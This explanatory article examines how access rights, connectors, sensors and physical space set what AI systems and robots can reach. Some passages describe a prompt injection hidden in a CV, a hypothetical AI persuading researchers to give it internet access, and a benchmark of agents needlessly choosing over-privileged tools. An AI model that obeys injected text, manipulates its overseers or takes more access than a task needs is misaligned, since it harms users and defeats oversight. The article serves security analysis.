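# Operational Boundaries of AI Systems: How What a System Can Reach Determines Its Inputs and Its Risks

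## What an operational boundary is

The operational boundary of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the limit of what the system can read, sense and act on in a given deployment. The system's reach is everything inside that limit, which can include data sources, software tools, networks, rooms, roads and devices. A program that answers questions about a company's contracts can use only the contracts it has permission to open. A delivery robot has information about the far side of a wall only if a sensor, a map or a message supplies it. The boundary therefore limits what a system's answers and movements can depend on and how much damage the system can do.

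Computer security has used a narrower version of this idea for half a century. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a *domain* as the set of objects that a principal can access directly at a given moment. A principal is any entity to which a computer system grants authorizations. The paper also separates permission to read from permission to write, so a program may be allowed to read a file but not change it. Reach extends the idea of a domain from stored information to physical space and machinery.

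An access right is a digital or physical permission that lets a system use a particular resource or enter a particular space, such as a login to a mail account or permission to run vehicles on a city's streets. A system with an access right may still be unable to reach what the right covers. For example, a cleaning robot may have its owner's permission to enter the kitchen but be stuck in the hall because the door is shut. A program can also open a file that nobody meant it to have, because nobody restricted the file.

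### An invented household assistant

The example here is an invented household assistant built around a language model, an AI model that takes in text and, in this case, images, and produces text in response. Besides the owner's typed requests, the assistant reads five sources, and it can take five actions.

| Opening | Direction | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's mailbox | Input | A login to the mail account |
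| The owner's calendar | Input | A login to the calendar |
| The web | Input | An internet connection |
| The robot's camera | Input | Where the robot stands, which way it faces, the light |
| The robot's stored map | Input | A file on the robot, and how recently the robot updated it |
| Send mail | Action | Permission to send from the owner's account |
| Write calendar entries | Action | Permission to change the calendar |
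| Request web pages | Action | An internet connection |
| Drive the robot | Action | A wireless link, a charged battery, open doors |
| Unlock the front door | Action | A link to an electronic lock |

The web appears twice because the assistant has to send a request to someone else's computer before it can read a page. Page requests and sent mail are both outward channels, meaning actions that can carry information to someone outside. The assistant has no microphone, so an alarm ringing upstairs is not an input to it, however good the model is.

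*AI Paradigms and AI Safety* (Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes AI systems that interact with their surroundings through sensors and actuators (motors, locks and other moving parts), through digital objects, or through language. The household assistant does all three, so it is a convenient example.

### Declared and actual boundaries

A system's declared boundary is the one described in its documents, settings or instructions, and its actual boundary is the one it has in fact. Suppose the assistant's settings page lists "mail from family" as a source, but the software's login opens the whole mailbox. The declared boundary includes a few dozen messages, while the actual boundary includes every message in the mailbox, even those from the bank.

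The actual boundary can also be narrower than the settings suggest. If the calendar login has expired, the settings page may still list the calendar, and the owner will keep expecting reminders that never come. People then rely on information the system does not have, whereas a boundary that is too wide gives the system access that nobody assessed.

An owner who types "never open mail from the bank" has changed the declared boundary, but the login still opens the same mailbox. Whether the assistant obeys depends on how the model responds to the instruction, and that is not certain. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) says that a rule that rests on a model's training holds with some probability, which varies with the input and its context. It adds that a gatekeeper that refuses unauthorized requests 99% of the time still leaves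 an attacker the other 1% to exploit. A login that opens only family mail would keep the bank's mail out of reach whatever the model produced.

### The deployed system as the unit of study

A model is a trained network, made up of an architecture and weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. A deployed system adds prompts (the text that developers and users give the model), tools, data stores and sensors. The operational boundary depends on the deployment, so it can't be determined from the model alone. If the household assistant's model were installed at a bank's help desk, with a database of accounts in place of the mailbox and no robot, the system could reach almost nothing that it reached in the home, even though its weights would be the same.

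Parts outside the weights also change what a system can do. For this reason, *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023) centres its audit scheme on the AI system rather than the model. In its example, a model by itself has no skill at attacking computers, but the system may show that skill once its developer puts the documentation for an attack tool into the system prompt, the text that precedes every user's request. A retrieval database, from which software fetches passages for the model to use, can have the same effect. A laboratory that changes only the prompt may therefore need to repeat its safety tests. Christodorescu and colleagues, who approach AI agents from computer security, also examine whole systems rather than isolated models.

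The EU AI Act makes a similar distinction. Under recital 97, models are essential components of AI systems but are not AI systems on their own; they need further components, such as a user interface. The Act does not define AI agents, but the European Commission considers that an agent will typically count as an AI system because it usually has some form of interface.

People can still disagree about where the model ends and the system begins. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes how Clearview AI, a US company, trained a facial recognition system on up to three billion images. Regulators argued that the system violated privacy rights. Clearview answered that its algorithm was neutral because it was a separate technical component from its database of embeddings (strings of numbers that represent faces). The company continued to operate in most of the United States but not in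 the EU, Canada or Australia. Differences in privacy law explain most of that outcome, so the case does not settle which description was correct, but it does suggest why the deployed system is the better unit for questions of access. The algorithm cannot identify a stranger without faces to compare against, and the privacy complaint concerned what the two components could do together.

### Capabilities and access

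Sharkey and colleagues separate what a system can do from what its surroundings let it do. A system's *affordances* are the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that its surroundings offer, such as internet access, a robot arm, a program that runs code, or a large number of users. Sharkey and colleagues use this distinction to define three sets of capabilities.

*Absolute capabilities* are everything a system could do given any hypothetical set of affordances. A model in cold storage, which isn't running on any computer, still has the absolute capability to act as a chatbot even though no one can chat with it.

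*Contextual capabilities* are what the system could do right now, with its present affordances and surroundings. For example, web browsing is not a contextual capability of a system that has no internet connection, even if the system is able to browse in the absolute sense.

A system's *reachable capabilities* are its contextual capabilities plus whatever it could do with further affordances that it could eventually obtain from its current situation. For example, GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, may be unable to add two six-digit numbers unaided. If it can browse the web, it can get the answer from a calculator page, so the sum is within its reachable capabilities.

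The three sets nest:

contextual ⊆ reachable ⊆ absolute

Extra access enlarges the two inner sets but does not change the outer one. Training on a fixed body of text does roughly the opposite. It may greatly increase the system's absolute capabilities, but the system can act on almost nothing at that stage because it can only output predictions about the text.

Where the inner line falls depends on how many steps "right now" allows, and the definitions give no number. If the system in the calculator example can already browse, one could argue that the calculator is available to it right now, which would make the sum a contextual capability. Similarly, the household robot is in the hall but could see the kitchen after a ten-second drive. This ambiguity matters less for a safety assessment than it might seem, provided the assessor examines the reachable set as well as the list of present permissions.

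A system's reachable capabilities are difficult to determine because they depend on its abilities as well as its access. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a dangerous system that can only exchange text with researchers through a single terminal. Its contextual capabilities are small, but if it can persuade the researchers to give it internet access, its reachable capabilities are very large. A less able system behind the same terminal would have much smaller reachable capabilities.

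In ordinary cases, a system can gain access without persuading anyone. Many websites let customers sign in through an emailed link. The household assistant can read its owner's mailbox and request web pages. If its requests can also submit forms, it can ask such a site for a link, open the email and enter the owner's account, even though nobody listed that account among its sources. In the terms above, using the account is a reachable capability, although the account itself is outside the assistant's reach, which covers only present access.

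It is also unclear whether a mailbox is part of the system or an affordance under this scheme. Sharkey and colleagues count a retrieval database as part of the system, so changing it can alter absolute capabilities, whereas changing tools and interfaces, which they count as affordances, cannot. A mailbox that the assistant searches before every answer resembles a retrieval database, while one that it opens through a mail program resembles a tool. This classification doesn't affect the operational boundary, which includes the messages either way.

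Their scheme also includes *propensities*, a system's tendencies to do one thing rather than another. GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, could write harmful content when users found the right wording, but it usually refused. The instruction about the bank's mail affects the system's propensities, whereas removing the login affects its affordances.

### Inputs, outputs and channels that change

A coarser way of sorting systems asks whether anything crosses the boundary at all, and in which direction. Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2019), in *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, distinguish four classes:

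- **No inputs, no outputs.** The system is formally isolated, like a simulation of artificial life that runs by itself.
- **Outputs only.** A generator of prime numbers could print wrong ones, and an automated philosopher could persuade its readers of something dangerous.
- **Inputs only.** A system that watches television might learn that its own environment is artificial and seek access to the world outside.
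- **Inputs and outputs.** Most AI systems belong here.

Several examples in the first three classes are thought experiments, used to show that closing one direction of traffic does not by itself make a system harmless. The fourth class is so large that knowing a system belongs to it is uninformative, and the 2019 survey divides it further by timing. In a simple chat, input and output alternate. At the other extreme, the household assistant can receive mail or act at any moment, so the owner has no fixed point at which to review a step.

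Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also observe that no system is fully isolated. Earthquakes shake computers, power supplies fail, and a machine that relies on satellite positioning may stop working when it loses the signal. It can be hard to tell where a system starts and ends, for instance when people do part of its computation. An operational boundary therefore covers only the openings that people can identify and, at least in principle, close, rather than everything that can affect the system.

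Some systems can change those openings themselves. One question in the survey is whether a system can alter the number, performance or nature of its input and output channels. A system that can alter its inputs might deceive itself, and one that can alter its actuators might gain or lose power unexpectedly. The system's behaviour and its channels then affect each other, which may make the whole unpredictable. This argument is conceptual and has no experiment behind it. When the household assistant drives the robot, it changes what the camera shows, and when it writes a calendar entry, it changes what it will later read there, but neither action adds an opening to the table. Registering with a web service that sends text messages would add an outward channel that no earlier test of the assistant covered. For this reason, Sharkey and colleagues want proposed changes of access to be audited.

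### Terms from security and engineering

*Least privilege* is the principle of granting only the access that the current task needs. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) applies it to software acting on a user's behalf as well as to users. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent posting a comment on a specific issue in GitLab, a service where programmers track their work. The agent needs to open that issue and write in the comment box, and it should have access to nothing else in GitLab or in the user's browser session.

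A *sandbox* is an isolated computing environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach. The idea predates AI agents by decades. The example in NIST's *Sandbox* entry is the Java applet, a small program that runs inside a web page.

*Untrusted input* is content that someone other than the system's owner or operator can write or place where the system will read it, such as incoming mail. *Prompt injection* is text in a system's input that the system wrongly follows as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a job candidate who hides a line in his CV telling a recruiter's CV-scoring system to approve him. He says this weakness exists because language models predict the next piece of text from all the text so far and enforce no separation between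 instructions and data.

An *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of conditions under which engineers designed an automated system to work. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, says that for vehicles these conditions can include geography, weather, time of day and road features. An ODD is a declared boundary, so a system can cross it if nothing enforces it. For example, if a car's ODD excludes heavy rain but nothing in the car checks for rain, the car can keep driving when heavy rain starts.

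## How access rights determine what a digital assistant can read

Suppose the household assistant's owner types, "When is the plumber coming?" The answer is in the owner's mailbox, and the language model can't use it until other software fetches the right message. What the model reads depends on the owner's login, the permissions that come with it, the tools available and the search the model runs.

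### One request, from login to answer

In this example, the assistant connects to the mailbox through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI applications to tools and data. An MCP *server* is a program that provides access to a resource, in this case the mailbox, through a set of tools. An MCP *client* is the part of the assistant's software that calls those tools. The login and permission steps here follow the standard's section on permissions, *Authorization* (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

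The client's first call carries no credentials, so the mail server refuses it and directs the client to an authorization server, which handles logins. The client opens a login page in a browser, where the owner signs in and approves the connection. The assistant can receive no more than the owner's account can access, since owners can only pass on access they have. An owner who signs in with a work account by mistake gives the assistant access to company mail.

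The authorization server then issues an *access token*, a string of characters that the client must attach to every later request. Each token is valid for only one server, so the mail server must reject a token meant for the calendar, even though the same person approved both connections.

*Scopes* are labels that name the operations a token permits, such as reading files. When the server refuses a client's first call, it should list the scopes the call needs, and the client should request only those. If the list is missing, the client requests every scope the server has published, which can greatly widen access. According to Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, this fallback exists because general-purpose clients rarely know enough about a particular service to choose among its scopes, so the authorization server and the user choose instead. Developers should publish a minimal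 set, and the guidance lists publishing every possible scope as a common mistake. If a developer makes this mistake and also omits the list from the refusal, the assistant will request every possible scope at the first login.

Access can also grow afterwards. If the owner next asks the assistant to reply to the plumber, a read-only token isn't enough. The server refuses the call and identifies the missing scope, and the client requests a new token with both the old scopes and the new one, so that it keeps the permissions other tasks need. This procedure has no step for dropping a scope after the reply is sent, so the assistant may still be able to send mail when its next task only involves reading.

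With a valid token, the client can use the server's tools, and the software shows the model a description of each one. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes between the availability of a tool and authorization to use it. The assistant may see a "delete message" tool that fails on every call because the token doesn't cover deletion. Conversely, if a mail server has no tool for opening attachments, the model can't read them even if the token would permit it.

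The model then writes a query. If the mailbox holds 20,000 messages, the word "plumber" might match 14 of them, and the search tool might return the newest five. Those five go into the model's *context*, the text it works from when it produces an answer. All 20,000 messages are still within the assistant's reach, because the model chooses the search word and can search again with a different one.

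Search results can also include material unrelated to the query. Email replies often quote earlier messages, so a result about the plumber may include an exchange about the owner's mortgage. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, point out that information remains in an agent's context after the permission used to read it has ended. If the owner cancels the access token, the assistant can't fetch more mail, but the messages it has already retrieved stay available to the model until the software discards the conversation.

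### The access matrix

Computer scientists have described permissions with an *access matrix* since the 1970s. Each row is a *subject*, meaning a person or program that can act, and each column is an *object*, something a subject can act on. The cell where they meet lists the *rights* that the subject has over the object. In symbols, M[s, o] is the set of rights that subject s holds over object o. A small matrix for the household might look like this:

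| Subject | Owner's mailbox | Owner's calendar | Robot's map | Front door lock | Partner's photo archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | read, send, delete | read, write, share | read, delete | lock, unlock | read |
| Owner's partner | none | read, write | read | lock, unlock | read, write, delete |
| Assistant | read, send | read, write | read | unlock | none |
| Robot's software | none | none | read, write | none | none |

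The assistant's row lists its rights, and the lock's column shows who can open the door. The matrix also shows that the partner can write in the calendar that the assistant reads, so the partner's words can end up in the model's context even though the partner has no rights over the assistant.

A matrix can be as detailed as its author likes. One with a separate column for every message could express "family mail only" exactly, but the mail service may not be able to enforce that rule if its only read scope covers the whole mailbox. The table omits the web because most public pages have no list of permitted readers.

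### Why listed rights understate reach

The matrix correctly shows that nobody has granted the assistant rights over the photo archive, but the assistant may still be able to access it.

The access matrix doesn't always show what the assistant can read. The owner might give the assistant access to a shared family folder that holds recipes, and the owner's partner might add medical letters a month later. The matrix entry for the folder would stay the same. Many file services also offer links that open a document for anyone who has the address, and this permission appears in nobody's row of the matrix. Similarly, if the owner adds the assistant to the "family" group in a smart-home app, it can see whatever the group can see, perhaps including doorbell recordings from before it joined.

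The login procedure in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) covers servers that clients reach over HTTP. Servers that run on the user's own computer usually take their credentials from that computer's environment instead, and they run with the same privileges as the client. Without a sandbox, a small local tool for renaming files can open everything the client can open, including saved passwords and keys.

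Tools can also call other tools or agents. Suppose the household assistant asks the partner's assistant which evening is free. The partner's assistant checks the partner's calendar with its own login and replies, "Not Thursday, there's a hospital appointment." The household assistant has now received information from a calendar it never had permission to open. Parkinson and colleagues treat tool servers as potentially hostile for a related reason. A server can use the full scope of its credentials, however small the request it receives.

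A graph can represent all of these routes. Each person, program, account, folder or device is a node, and an arrow from A to B means that whoever can use A can also use B. The access matrix supplies the arrows that start at each subject. Links, group memberships, stored passwords and calls between tools supply the rest. The assistant's reach is then the set of nodes that it can arrive at by following arrows:

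reach(a) = {v : a path of arrows leads from a to v}

To calculate it, start with the assistant alone, add every node that an arrow from the current set points to, and repeat until nothing new appears. For the photo archive, the path has three steps:

1. **Assistant → mailbox.** The owner's login lets the assistant read all the mail.
2. **Mailbox → family folder.** The partner once emailed a link to a folder that anyone with the link can open.
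3. **Family folder → photo archive.** A text file in the folder contains the archive's password. If the assistant's web requests can submit forms, it can log in.

The owner or the partner created each of these openings for an ordinary reason, and neither decided to give the assistant the photos. The rights also change along the path, which begins with permission to read mail and ends with a password that lets its holder delete pictures, so it helps to track operations as well as places. Parkinson and colleagues do this with an agent's *effective authority*, the set of operation–resource pairs that it can bring about at a given moment, directly or through a credential or tool server it can reach.

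The graph should include an arrow only if the permission or credential already exists, so it leaves out accounts that the assistant could enter by requesting a sign-in link. The calculation also assumes that the arrows don't change. When actions can create new rights, it is harder to determine whether anyone can compute how rights spread in general.

The graph gives an upper limit on what the assistant might read, since a path to the archive doesn't mean the model will notice the link, open the folder and try the password. The limit is still useful because it shows which accounts an error or an attacker could affect and how hard access can be to remove. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system that applies this reasoning to delegation between agents. In VERA, withdrawing one grant removes access to a shared agent only when no other valid path leads to it. In the household, deleting the partner's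 email removes the second step, but the assistant can still reach the folder if a calendar entry contains the same link.

In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) recommend tracking permissions and information separately, with one graph that records who passed authority to whom and another that records where content came from and where it can go. The mailbox is in both, because the owner has authorized the assistant to read it and it also brings in untrusted input. A valid permission to read a message does not show that its contents are trustworthy.

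### Borrowed rights and a separate identity

The household assistant uses its owner's login, so it can do anything in the mailbox that the owner can, except what the scopes exclude. Developers call this *delegated* access. Parkinson and colleagues show how broad it can be with a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. If the user signs in with an older type of token that has the general repository scope, the assistant gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, and they work in every repository the user can access. To summarize the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs only two read-only tools in that repository.

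GitHub also offers finer tokens that permit reading in a single repository. They suit the summary well, but if the user next wants help with a failing build, the assistant has to write code, and the task after that may involve a different repository. Christodorescu and colleagues made the same point in their GitLab comment when they said that nobody knows the minimum access until somebody states the task. A phone app does the same few things every day, so its developer can request permissions in advance. A general assistant's needs change with each request, so permissions that cover every request give it more access than most requests need.

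The alternative is to give the assistant its own identity, with a separate row in the matrix. The household assistant could have its own mail address, and the owner's mail program could forward only messages from relatives to it, so the assistant would never receive mail from the bank. Parkinson and colleagues report that industry guidance favours this arrangement, but add that it is often hard to achieve for agents with varied tasks.

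In Microsoft's Azure cloud, for example, an agent can have a *managed identity*. As Zuplo's *Authenticate an MCP server with Microsoft Entra ID (Azure AD) managed identity* explains, the agent requests a token from Azure for one particular server. The server checks who issued the token, which organization it belongs to and which server it is for, and then identifies the calling program from it. The agent's configuration contains no password to steal. However, the token identifies a program rather than a person, so the server needs another way to identify the user whose question it is answering.

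That gap can make a separate identity more dangerous than a borrowed one. A company assistant's own account might be able to open every personnel file. An employee who may only see her own file asks the assistant what a colleague earns. The file server checks the assistant's permissions, not hers, and returns the salary. Security researchers call this the *confused deputy* problem, which Surapani and colleagues describe as an intermediary using authority that the original requester may not have. If the assistant had used the employee's own token, the file server would have applied her limits and refused.

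Neither arrangement is always narrower. Borrowed access is too broad when the user has far more rights than the task needs, and so is separate access when the assistant serves people with fewer rights than its own. A deployment can use both. In *Whose Authority Reaches the Tools?*, Stevens (2026) chooses the arrangement for each server. His example agent runs one query with the employee's authority and uses its own identity for BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, while the backend sends email after approval.

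### Connector standards in late 2026

MCP builds its permission rules on OAuth, an older standard that lets people give an application limited access to an account without telling it their password. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) reports that the first version of MCP, from November 2024, had no authorization framework, so each developer had to invent one. MCP adopted OAuth in March 2025. In June 2025 it began requiring clients to name the server for which they want a token, to stop a malicious server from collecting tokens that open other services. A November 2025 revision recommended a new way for clients to identify themselves. The revision of 28 July 2026, the latest the paper covers, requires clients to check which authorization server has answered them.

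Authorization is still optional in MCP, and Dhamsania warns that servers from the first year probably carry outdated assumptions. He also claims that MCP never standardized how callers prove who they are or what they may access. The claim about identity seems to conflict with his own list of revisions, which deal mostly with proving identity. The claim about access is more accurate, because the standard specifies how a client asks for a scope, but the people who run a service decide what each scope allows. MCP's security guidance warns developers against changing the meaning of a scope without announcing a new version. An assistant's token could look the same before and after such a change but give access to different things.

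The ordinary procedure also depends on users reading consent screens. *Consent fatigue*, a term used in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Implementing enterprise-managed MCP authorization in Keycloak*, means approving requests blindly after seeing too many of them. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. The figure suggests that a consent screen seldom stops an assistant from getting the access it requests, but it doesn't show that users were careless, because most of those prompts may have deserved approval.

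Companies can now control access centrally instead of leaving the decision to individual users. Carleton (2026) announced in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* that an MCP extension for this purpose was stable in June 2026. An administrator enables a server for the organization, and the company's identity provider, which handles employee logins, grants or denies access according to each person's groups and role. Employees don't see a consent screen for each server. Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension, and Anthropic added it to its Claude products.

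Central control could either narrow or widen an assistant's reach. It lets a company block a server, keep one record of access decisions and prevent employees from connecting personal accounts to work tools by mistake. But an employee's assistant also connects at first login to every server that the administrator has enabled for that employee, so someone who would have connected only a calendar may get a design tool and a project database as well. If the employee's groups grant too much access, the assistant gets that access too.

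### Measurements of excess access

Excess access was common before AI agents. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis of several cloud services, in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions. They also cite a study that found excessive privileges in 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows. AI assistants often work through accounts and tokens of this kind, though neither figure is about assistants.

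Parkinson and colleagues mention a test by Yang, Bu and colleagues (*When Lower Privileges Suffice*, 2026) of which tools agents choose. Across 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 agents chose a more privileged tool than necessary in more than 30% of cases. The paper's opening example is a question about a calendar. A narrow tool that reads the calendar can answer it, and so can a broad workspace tool that also opens email and files. An agent that picks the broad tool may read far more than the question needs.

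Each scenario gives the agent a task and six simulated tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher. Every tool can complete the task alone, so the agent never needs a higher-privilege one. The researchers checked this by having two language models judge each tool, and kept it only if both found it sufficient. Two people with experience in AI safety then reviewed the remaining scenarios. The tasks cover eight fields, including databases, healthcare and media.

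The researchers also made the lower-privilege tools fail at times, with errors unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. The agent could retry the tool, switch to another or stop, within a limit of five turns. They counted a scenario as over-privileged if the agent used any higher-privilege tool while a sufficient lower-privilege one remained untried.

Qwen3-8B, a small model whose weights are public, did so in 64.9% of scenarios, and LLaMA-3.1-8B in 55.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Failures strongly affected the results. GPT-5.2 went straight to a higher-privilege tool in only 5 scenarios, but turned to one in 13 more after trying one lower-privilege tool and in another 35 after trying two.

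Some of these choices were arguably sensible. After two tools have failed, an agent has reason to doubt the third, and a person in the same position might also use the administrator account. The scoring rule doesn't account for this, because it treats every untried tool as a good alternative. This flaw explains much of GPT-5.2's score, but an agent has no such excuse when it picks the broad tool before anything has gone wrong. The simulation also doesn't show how often real tools fail in this way, and the rates may not carry over to newer models.

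Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce their unnecessary use of privileged tools. Yang and colleagues applied one such method to two small models, and both became much less willing to carry out harmful tasks. However, the rate of unnecessary privileged tool use fell from 68.8% to 62.5% in one model and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. Instructions to prefer the least privileged tool reduced the rate, but less so once tools began to fail. Training aimed specifically at such use worked better and lowered Qwen3-8B's rate to about 27%.

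The agents in these tests had permission to use all six tools, so the rates describe their propensities and not their boundaries.

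## How physical space determines what a robot senses and does

The household assistant can search its owner's mailbox from anywhere with an internet connection, but its robot can see only what is around it. If the owner asks whether the oven is on while the robot is in the hall, the robot has to drive to the kitchen and look at the dial.

### Position, sensors and maps

A camera's *field of view* is the angle it covers. With a 60-degree field of view, a camera covers a strip about 3.5 metres wide at a distance of three metres, but only about 1.2 metres wide at one metre. A robot that drives up to the oven to read the dial may therefore lose sight of the worktop beside it. A sensor's mounting height also affects what it detects. Many cleaning robots carry a laser scanner that measures distances in a single flat plane. If that plane is 10 cm above the floor, the scanner detects the legs of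 a table but misses the tabletop and any cable lying on the floor.

The software that processes a robot's camera images may need a certain level of detail. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt et al., 2026), a white paper from an engineering congress, says that a model trained on simulated 1080p images will fail if the real camera produces only 800 by 600 pixels. The paper reports no test of this claim, which is probably too strong as a general rule, since finding a doorway takes much less detail than reading a label.

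A robot's movements also change what it can sense. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a knock shifts a mobile robot's camera mount, so the software places an obstacle farther from the planned path than it really is. The robot sets off with too little clearance. When it turns, the obstacle leaves the camera's view, leaving the software only the wrong estimate to plan with. A collision monitor that uses the same estimate may approve the route. A second camera in another position, or a proximity sensor on a separate mount, could trigger a stop in time.

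A stored map covers areas the robot's sensors can't currently detect. The household robot can plan a route from the hall to the kitchen because it recorded the kitchen's walls last week. If the owner has since moved the table, the route may run through the table's new position until the robot gets close enough to detect it. Locking the study door prevents the robot from capturing new images of the study, but the old floor plan stays on the robot.

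### Doors, lifts and charging points

Suppose a delivery robot works on the ground floor of a six-storey office building. The building manager connects it to the lift controller so it can request a floor and receive a message when the doors are open. This permission adds five floors to the robot's reach, along with every room on them whose door stands open. It also adds inputs, because the robot's camera now records whiteboards and people on all six floors, although the manager only meant to let it deliver parcels.

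In the previous section's access graph, the new arrow runs from the robot to the lift, which already has arrows to every floor. A narrower permission would let the robot call the lift only for the floor of its current delivery.

A robot can also sometimes reach places that its digital permissions don't cover. A robot with an arm may be able to press the lift button, and a helpful employee may hold a locked door open for it. In Sharkey and colleagues' terms, the rooms behind that door are among the robot's reachable capabilities even though it has no key.

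Battery charge also limits how far a robot can go. A robot that travels at 0.5 metres per second for 90 minutes covers 2.7 km. If the only charging point is at its starting position, it can go at most 1.35 km before it has to turn back, and less if it keeps a reserve. With permission to use a second charger on the sixth floor, it could stay there indefinitely.

### The network link

A network connection also lets people far from the building reach a robot. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in physical AI systems, divides these systems into four layers. The lowest contains sensors and motors, the next contains operating systems and communication software, and the third makes decisions. The top layer connects the robot to remote computers, which send it software updates and collect its data, some of it private.

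The robot sends images, maps and fault reports over this link and receives updates and driving commands. Closing the front door doesn't stop traffic in either direction. The owner accepts the terms in an app, but the camera also records visitors, children and tradespeople, who may not have agreed to have their images sent.

In October 2024, the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that intruders had taken control of Ecovacs Deebot X2 robot vacuums in several US cities earlier that year. One owner, in Minnesota, heard his robot shouting racist abuse and saw in the app that a stranger was using its live camera and remote driving controls. A PIN was supposed to protect both functions, but according to ABC, only the phone app checked it, not the company's server or the robot. An intruder who bypassed that check could therefore watch the room and drive the robot through it.

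The standards for industrial robots now cover this risk. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for such robots. The 2025 edition requires an assessment of cyber threats and measures against unauthorized access to the controls, which the 2011 edition didn't mention. It also sets conditions for activating remote control and for the priority of local control. However, Part 1 excludes household consumer products and service robots that interact with the public, so it would not have applied to the vacuum cleaners.

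### Geofences and keep-out zones

A *geofence* is a limit that software defines in geographical coordinates, such as the edge of a field that a drone should not leave. A *keep-out zone* is an area on a robot's map that its route planner treats as closed. Both are declared boundaries, and they limit movement only if the machine determines its position correctly and responds in time.

Take a drone flying towards the edge of a field at 10 metres per second. Its software repeats four steps many times a second:

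1. **Estimate the position.** The software combines satellite signals with readings from motion sensors.
2. **Allow for error.** The software assumes that the estimate may be wrong by up to 3 metres.
3. **Measure the distance to the limit.** The software calculates the distance from the estimated position to the nearest part of the fence.
4. **Respond.** If the drone may soon be unable to stop in time, the software makes it brake and hover. Other designs turn back or land.

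The moment for braking follows from the drone's speed *v*, its reaction time *t*, its deceleration *a* and the assumed error *e*. The software should brake when the estimated distance *d* satisfies

d ≤ e + v·t + v²/(2a)

With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, the drone travels 5 metres before it starts to brake and 12.5 metres while braking. Adding the 3-metre error gives 20.5 metres. If the estimate is exact, the drone stops 3 metres inside the fence.

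Now suppose satellite signals bounce off a nearby building, and the position estimate makes the fence seem 12 metres farther away than it is. The software still brakes when the estimated distance is 20.5 metres, but the true distance is 8.5 metres. The drone stops 9 metres outside the fence, while its logged position is 3 metres inside. Anyone who checks only the log will conclude that the geofence worked. An error in the opposite direction would make the drone stop too early, which is safer here but could leave it hovering over a road it was supposed to cross.

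If the signal disappears, the software can complete the first step only briefly, because position estimates from motion sensors alone drift. The designer has to choose a response in advance, and each option has risks. Landing may put the drone in a lake, and hovering uses up the battery.

A deliberate attack is harder to handle than noise. Feng and colleagues note that false satellite signals can corrupt a machine's position estimate, and that checks on the wording of instructions may not detect the resulting unsafe movement. A wider margin helps little, because an attacker who supplies false positions can make the error large enough to exceed it. Comparing the satellite position with a camera's view of the ground would help more, because the attacker would have to falsify both.

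Keep-out zones indoors have a similar weakness. The owner of the household robot might draw a rectangle around the nursery on the robot's map. The robot finds its position by matching its laser readings to the map. If someone carries it to another room while it is switched off, it may match the readings to the wrong place, and the rectangle then covers the wrong part of the floor. A closed nursery door keeps the robot out even when its position estimate is wrong.

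The zone also limits only where the robot drives, so the robot can still film the cot from the hall through an open door. To protect privacy, the owner needs a separate limit on recording, such as a lens cover or software that deletes images of the nursery before they leave the robot. Unlike a lens cover, the software depends on the same position estimate.

### Keeping a distance from people

People move, so a fixed line on a map can't keep a robot away from them. Many factory robots use *speed and separation monitoring*, in which sensors track the distance to the nearest person and the robot slows down or stops as that distance shrinks. The robot must begin stopping at the *protective separation distance*. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) quotes its definition as the shortest permissible distance between any hazardous moving part of the robot system and any person in the shared workspace.

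Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give the formula from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016 for robots that work alongside people:

S = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

In the example below, a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot arm moving at 1.0 metre per second. The arm takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to brake evenly to a stop.

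| Term | What it measures | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sh | How far the person moves while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| Sr | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Ss | How far the robot moves while braking | ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 | 0.15 |
| C | How far a body part can enter the sensing field before the sensor detects it | Assumed | 0.20 |
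| Zd | Uncertainty in the person's measured position | Assumed | 0.10 |
| Zr | Uncertainty in the robot's position | Assumed | 0.05 |

S = 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 1.24 m

The person's own movement accounts for just over half of the total. Hartmann and colleagues report that the formulas moved from ISO/TS 15066 into Annex L of ISO 10218-2:2025, where they are binding. The table of contents of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) also lists Annex L as normative, meaning mandatory.

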